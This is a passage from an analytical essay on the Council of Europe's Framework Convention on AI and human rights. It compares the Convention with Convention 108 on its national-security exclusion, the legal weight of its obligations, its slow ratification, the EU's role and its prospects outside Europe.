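Convention 108 allows only limited exceptions for state security, but the AI Convention's exclusion is broader. A Party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding" that these activities respect international law and the Party's democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The January 2023 draft had excluded only defence.

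The two main negotiators, the United States and the EU, reversed roles on national security. Hoxtell reports that the United States wanted to include it, partly so that governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act because the EU's founding treaties leave it to them, and they then gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the AI Convention. The United States eventually gave way.

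According to the explanatory report, the national-security exclusion does not extend to ordinary police work where national security is not at stake, or to dual-use systems when they are used for civilian purposes. Existing human-rights treaties also still apply to security services. But the AI Convention adds no safeguards of its own in this area and, unlike Convention 108, does not require a state to justify each use of the exception.

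### Did the negotiators trade substance for breadth?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group that studies automated decisions, said that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal" and warned that the security exemption could become a cover for abuses. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, wanted independent oversight and explicit bans on some uses of AI. Civil-society groups could speak in the plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but governments excluded them from the drafting group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied its publication of the first draft, attributed the exclusion to the United States. According to Hoxtell, the United Kingdom and some EU states also wanted confidentiality, and the Commission, which had at first favoured open drafting, gave in.

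The negotiators replied that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer states. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be "binding yet flexible" so that countries could fit them to their own laws. The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, also put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. CAHAI had already warned in 2020 that governments might reject an overly rigid treaty.

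This is a reasonable defence of flexibility in general, but the concession matters less for the EU than for others, because the AI Act protects people there whatever the treaty says about companies. The concession weakens protection for people in countries that have no such law and whose governments choose "other appropriate measures". It also achieved less than the negotiators hoped, at least for now, since Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify.

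### What the obligations amount to in law

The AI Convention's central duty, in Article 4, is to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with a Party's existing human-rights obligations. The drafters said in the explanatory report that they did not intend to create new human rights. Many articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, which it can do through laws it passed long before the treaty. Convention 108 added more to existing law, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in general terms and Convention 108 spelled out what people could demand from whoever held their data.

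Thresholds weaken some of the duties further. Article 14 requires documentation for systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and Article 15's procedural safeguards apply only where a system "significantly impacts" people's enjoyment of those rights. Human-rights law normally requires a remedy for minor interferences too, though the procedure may be simpler. The treaty leaves open who decides what is significant. A person who never learns that an AI system was involved would also struggle to contest its decision.

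The AI Convention bans nothing outright. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022) had provided for bans on systems that posed an unacceptable risk. The final text requires each Party only to "assess the need" for a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The lack of fixed risk categories does have one advantage. Under the AI Act, a system that helps officials examine asylum claims can be exempt from the strict rules for high-risk systems if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The AI Convention has no such exemption. Its general duties cover any AI system that a public authority uses and that could interfere with human rights, unless one of the treaty's exclusions applies.

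Courts may also make the principles more specific than the negotiators did. When someone challenges an automated decision, the European Court of Human Rights could use the AI Convention to interpret their rights, as it has used Convention 108. That would help people in the Council of Europe's member states, but people in Canada, Japan or Uruguay cannot bring a case against their governments in that court and would depend on their own courts.

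## Is the AI Convention spreading as Convention 108 did?

The AI Convention is not in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty record listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The signatories are 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, and five countries outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 2 December, the front page of the Council of Europe's Treaty Office listed recent signatures of other treaties, but none of the AI Convention.

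The treaty could not have entered into force by early December, even if several states had ratified it in the autumn. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins with the fifth ratification. The fifth would have had to reach Strasbourg by the end of August, and in October there was still only one. Some websites contradict this. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. None of the three has ratified, and France has not signed.

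New signatures have become rare. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU after the first year. The records show only four more in the fifteen months since then: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 was the 21st, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In mid-October the Dutch database's change log for the convention had no later entry. The last country outside Europe to sign was Uruguay, in September 2025.

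### Why the EU's ratification counts only once

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three, because the EU is not a member state.

The EU also joins in place of its 27 members, all of which belong to the Council of Europe. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) treated the treaty as an "EU only" agreement. Under EU law, the Union alone may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules, and the Commission argued that the AI Act already regulates the same matters as the treaty. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last step fell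 to the Council of the European Union, where the EU's governments vote and which is separate from the Council of Europe. Its *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), dated 21 April, confirms that "only the Union should become a party".

The treaty itself allows EU countries to join individually, since Article 27 has a rule for Parties that are EU members. Hoxtell expected them to join, and his GPPi policy brief of December 2025, *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, called for swift ratification by both the EU and its member states. The April decision rules out individual ratification by member states for now.

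The three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. The fifth ratification could come from any other signatory. If Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay all ratified, the treaty would have six ratifications but would not be in force without the three from Council of Europe members.

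Hoxtell thinks the treaty will probably reach the threshold, and that seems right, since ratification by three of the 15 candidates would be enough. The EU took twenty months from signature to ratification, although it had already passed the law it uses to comply. A smaller government that signed in 2024 or 2025 may still be working through its own procedure.

### The states that have to wait

States that did not help draft the treaty cannot be invited to join until it is in force, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) confirms. The Council of Europe has courted several of these states. Its web page for the committee that negotiated the treaty, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, lists Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana as observer states. The page does not list them among the non-members that took part in the drafting, so they came too late to sign. It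 also describes the treaty as open for signature by non-members "regardless of" whether they took part, which contradicts Article 30.

The delay is already long for these three countries and could easily last until 2028. If all the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Mexico's quick accession to Convention 108 took a little over thirteen months. A state that applied on the first possible day and moved at Mexico's pace would become a Party around the middle of 2028.

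The Conference of the Parties should have adopted its rules by then, because the treaty gives it twelve months to do so. States that must accede would then join with the voting and reporting arrangements already in place. Meanwhile, Ecuador can apply to join Convention 108 and its amending protocol at any time.

### The two treaties at the same age

Convention 108 was 27 months old in late April 1983, and the AI Convention reached that age in early December 2026.

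| | Convention 108, April 1983 | AI Convention, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | No | No |
| Ratifications | Fewer than the required five | One, by the EU |
| Non-European signatories | None (non-members could not sign) | Five |
| Non-European states bound | None | None |

The AI Convention is not yet behind Convention 108's pace of ratification. Convention 108 entered into force in October 1985. Under the three-month rule, that puts its fifth ratification in June of that year, more than four years after it opened for signature. The AI Convention would match that pace if it received its fifth ratification by early 2029.

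But Convention 108 required more of its first members, which had to write its principles into domestic law when many countries had no data-protection law at all, so one would expect ratifications of the AI Convention to come faster. The EU's single ratification, however, covers 27 countries that each had to ratify Convention 108 separately. A simple count of Parties will therefore always favor the older treaty. Europe can supply at most 20 Parties to the AI Convention (the EU and the 19 Council of Europe members outside it), whereas all 46 Council of Europe members are Parties to Convention 108.

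Countries outside Europe showed interest in the AI Convention much earlier than they did in Convention 108, partly because the drafters let some non-members sign. Canada, Japan and the United States have signed the AI Convention but never joined Convention 108. Of the eight non-European Parties to Convention 108, only Uruguay has signed the AI Convention, although Argentina and Mexico could also sign. Outside Europe, Convention 108 spread among Latin American and African countries that had no part in writing it, while the AI Convention has so far attracted mainly rich countries that negotiated its text.

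The comparison can establish only that a slow start doesn't prevent a treaty from spreading later, not that the AI Convention will spread. Convention 108 gained its first non-European Party 32 years after it opened, by which time governments hoped that accession would help them win an EU adequacy decision. The comparison also suffers from selection bias, since the Council of Europe chose Convention 108 as a precedent because it had spread. At the AI Convention's current age, a treaty that began just as slowly and stayed small would be an equally fair comparison.

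### What a government gains by joining

Convention 108 offered Parties freer data transfers with one another and a better case for an adequacy decision. The Council of Europe's other favourite precedent, the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, lets Parties ask one another to preserve and hand over computer data for criminal investigations. Prosecutors who need evidence stored on foreign servers therefore have a practical reason to want their government to join.

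Hoxtell instead attributes the Budapest Convention's longevity to its drafters' decision to build it around rights and principles rather than particular technologies. The AI Convention shares that design. This explains well why a treaty stays usable for decades, but not why governments join in the first place, and the AI Convention gives them much less reason to join than either precedent does.

The AI Convention's main attraction is that it requires little of the countries that join. Hoxtell thinks it may appeal to those with no experience of regulating AI, which would get guidance and some international legitimacy without a heavy administrative burden. They could also base their own laws on its principles instead of copying another country's. However, a country can borrow the principles without ratifying the convention, as dozens did with European data-protection rules.

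The same is true of HUDERIA, the impact-assessment method that the Council of Europe developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Organisations use it to evaluate how an AI system affects people's rights and democratic institutions, and to document and reduce the risks. The Council of Europe has tested it with members and observers. In June 2025 it also ran a "HUDERIA Academy", a training session with about 100 participants from 30 countries, some of them from small and medium-sized companies. For a ministry with no AI specialists, this may be the most useful thing on offer. But states can use HUDERIA without signing the convention, and when Hoxtell wrote, it was unclear whether funding for such training would continue.

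Article 25 of the AI Convention comes closest to the practical help that the Budapest Convention offers. It requires Parties to exchange useful information about AI that could significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that emerge in research or in the private sector. But it also encourages them to include non-Parties, so states may benefit from these exchanges without joining. Parties that are not members of the Council of Europe must also help pay for the Conference of the Parties.

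### Outreach in Latin America and Africa

The Council of Europe has little to offer countries in return for joining, so it has had to rely on persuasion. Its AI committee gave priority to Latin America and Africa. Its director for human rights, Hanne Juncher, presented the treaty to the African Union in Cairo in November 2024. In February 2025, the Council held an event on Africa's role in AI governance alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Canada and Japan signed just before that event, according to the Council of Europe.

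Hoxtell attributed Uruguay's signature to the outreach. The outreach may have mattered less than he suggested, because Uruguay had helped draft the AI Convention and was the first non-European Party to Convention 108. He also reported that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea were interested in becoming observers. Three of the six appear on the committee's list. The committee's mandate ended in 2025, and a new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies has replaced it. Hoxtell expected the observers to keep their status in the new committee.

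Observer status is a modest commitment. Under Convention 108, some countries have used it as a first step towards membership and others as a substitute for it. Cameroon and Ghana could not currently go beyond observer status even if they wanted to.

### The first Parties and the Conference

Only Parties will have a seat in the Conference of the Parties, and a seat will carry the most influence at the beginning. The first Parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, so each can withhold agreement until it gets what it wants. They will also decide what the national reports must contain and how the Conference handles them. Hoxtell thinks that if a few important states ratify, others may follow to avoid leaving these decisions to them.

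He wants the Conference to publish the reports, give civil-society groups a formal role and review how each country applies the treaty. The text requires none of these. He also concedes that strict reporting could deter governments that have not yet joined. The same trade-off weakened the text during the negotiations. The first Parties will find it hard to put off the choice, because amendments take effect only when every Party has accepted them.

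The EU intends to ask for 27 votes, one for each of its member states. If the treaty entered into force with the minimum of five Parties, including the EU, and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. In the committee of Convention 108, EU countries are 27 of the 55 Parties. Whether the AI Convention gives every Party an equal voice, as Hoxtell describes, depends on how the first Parties answer the EU's request, which any of them could refuse. Under the Council of the European Union's plan, the Commission should respond to a refusal by proposing to let the member states join alongside the EU, which could add up to 27 European Parties.

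The EU's governments have also told the Commission not to discuss national security in the Conference or take any position on it. Other Parties that want to narrow the treaty's security exclusion will therefore get no help from the EU, the largest participant.

### The United States

The United States signed the AI Convention under President Biden on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. According to Hoxtell, his administration hoped the treaty would unite democracies around responsible government use of AI and help in the rivalry with China. American negotiators accepted obligations for contractors largely because these matched Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump has since revoked that order, removing much of the domestic policy behind the American position.

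Hoxtell thinks the United States is unlikely to ratify the treaty under Trump, based partly on an interview with a government participant in the negotiations. The American signature still stands, so a later administration could pursue ratification. The treaty can enter into force without the United States, since the three ratifications it most needs must come from Europe. But American absence damages the treaty's reach, because other governments may follow Washington's example. Ratification might have changed little for American companies, given the treaty's loose terms for the private sector.

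### Hoxtell's case that the treaty can still grow

Hoxtell's December 2025 brief is the most developed argument that the treaty has a future outside Europe. He points out that the Council of Europe has decades of experience with digital treaties and that broad principles can adapt as the technology changes. He places most of his hopes in the EU, which he wanted to ratify early and then use diplomacy and development money to bring in other countries, through training, regional workshops and model laws. He also suggested presenting trustworthy AI as competitive AI, to answer governments that think regulation holds back their industries.

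He cites Convention 108+ as evidence that Council of Europe treaties can reach beyond Europe. This precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the non-European states joined the original 1981 treaty, and the revised one, Convention 108+, is still not in force.

Hoxtell himself has substantial doubts. Governments now talk about AI mainly in terms of competition and security, which leaves less room for a treaty about rights. China, India and most of the Global South had no part in the negotiations. The Council of Europe has had less money since it expelled Russia. A civil-society representative whom he interviewed added that the treaty's success could lead some states to seek a weaker agreement elsewhere, as those that disliked the Budapest Convention's strict standards did at the United Nations.

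The EU has since followed his first piece of advice and ratified. No other signatory ratified between then and the October record. Hoxtell wrote in November 2025 that a purely European treaty had become more likely than when negotiations began in 2022. The one ratification and all four signatures recorded since he wrote have come from Europe.
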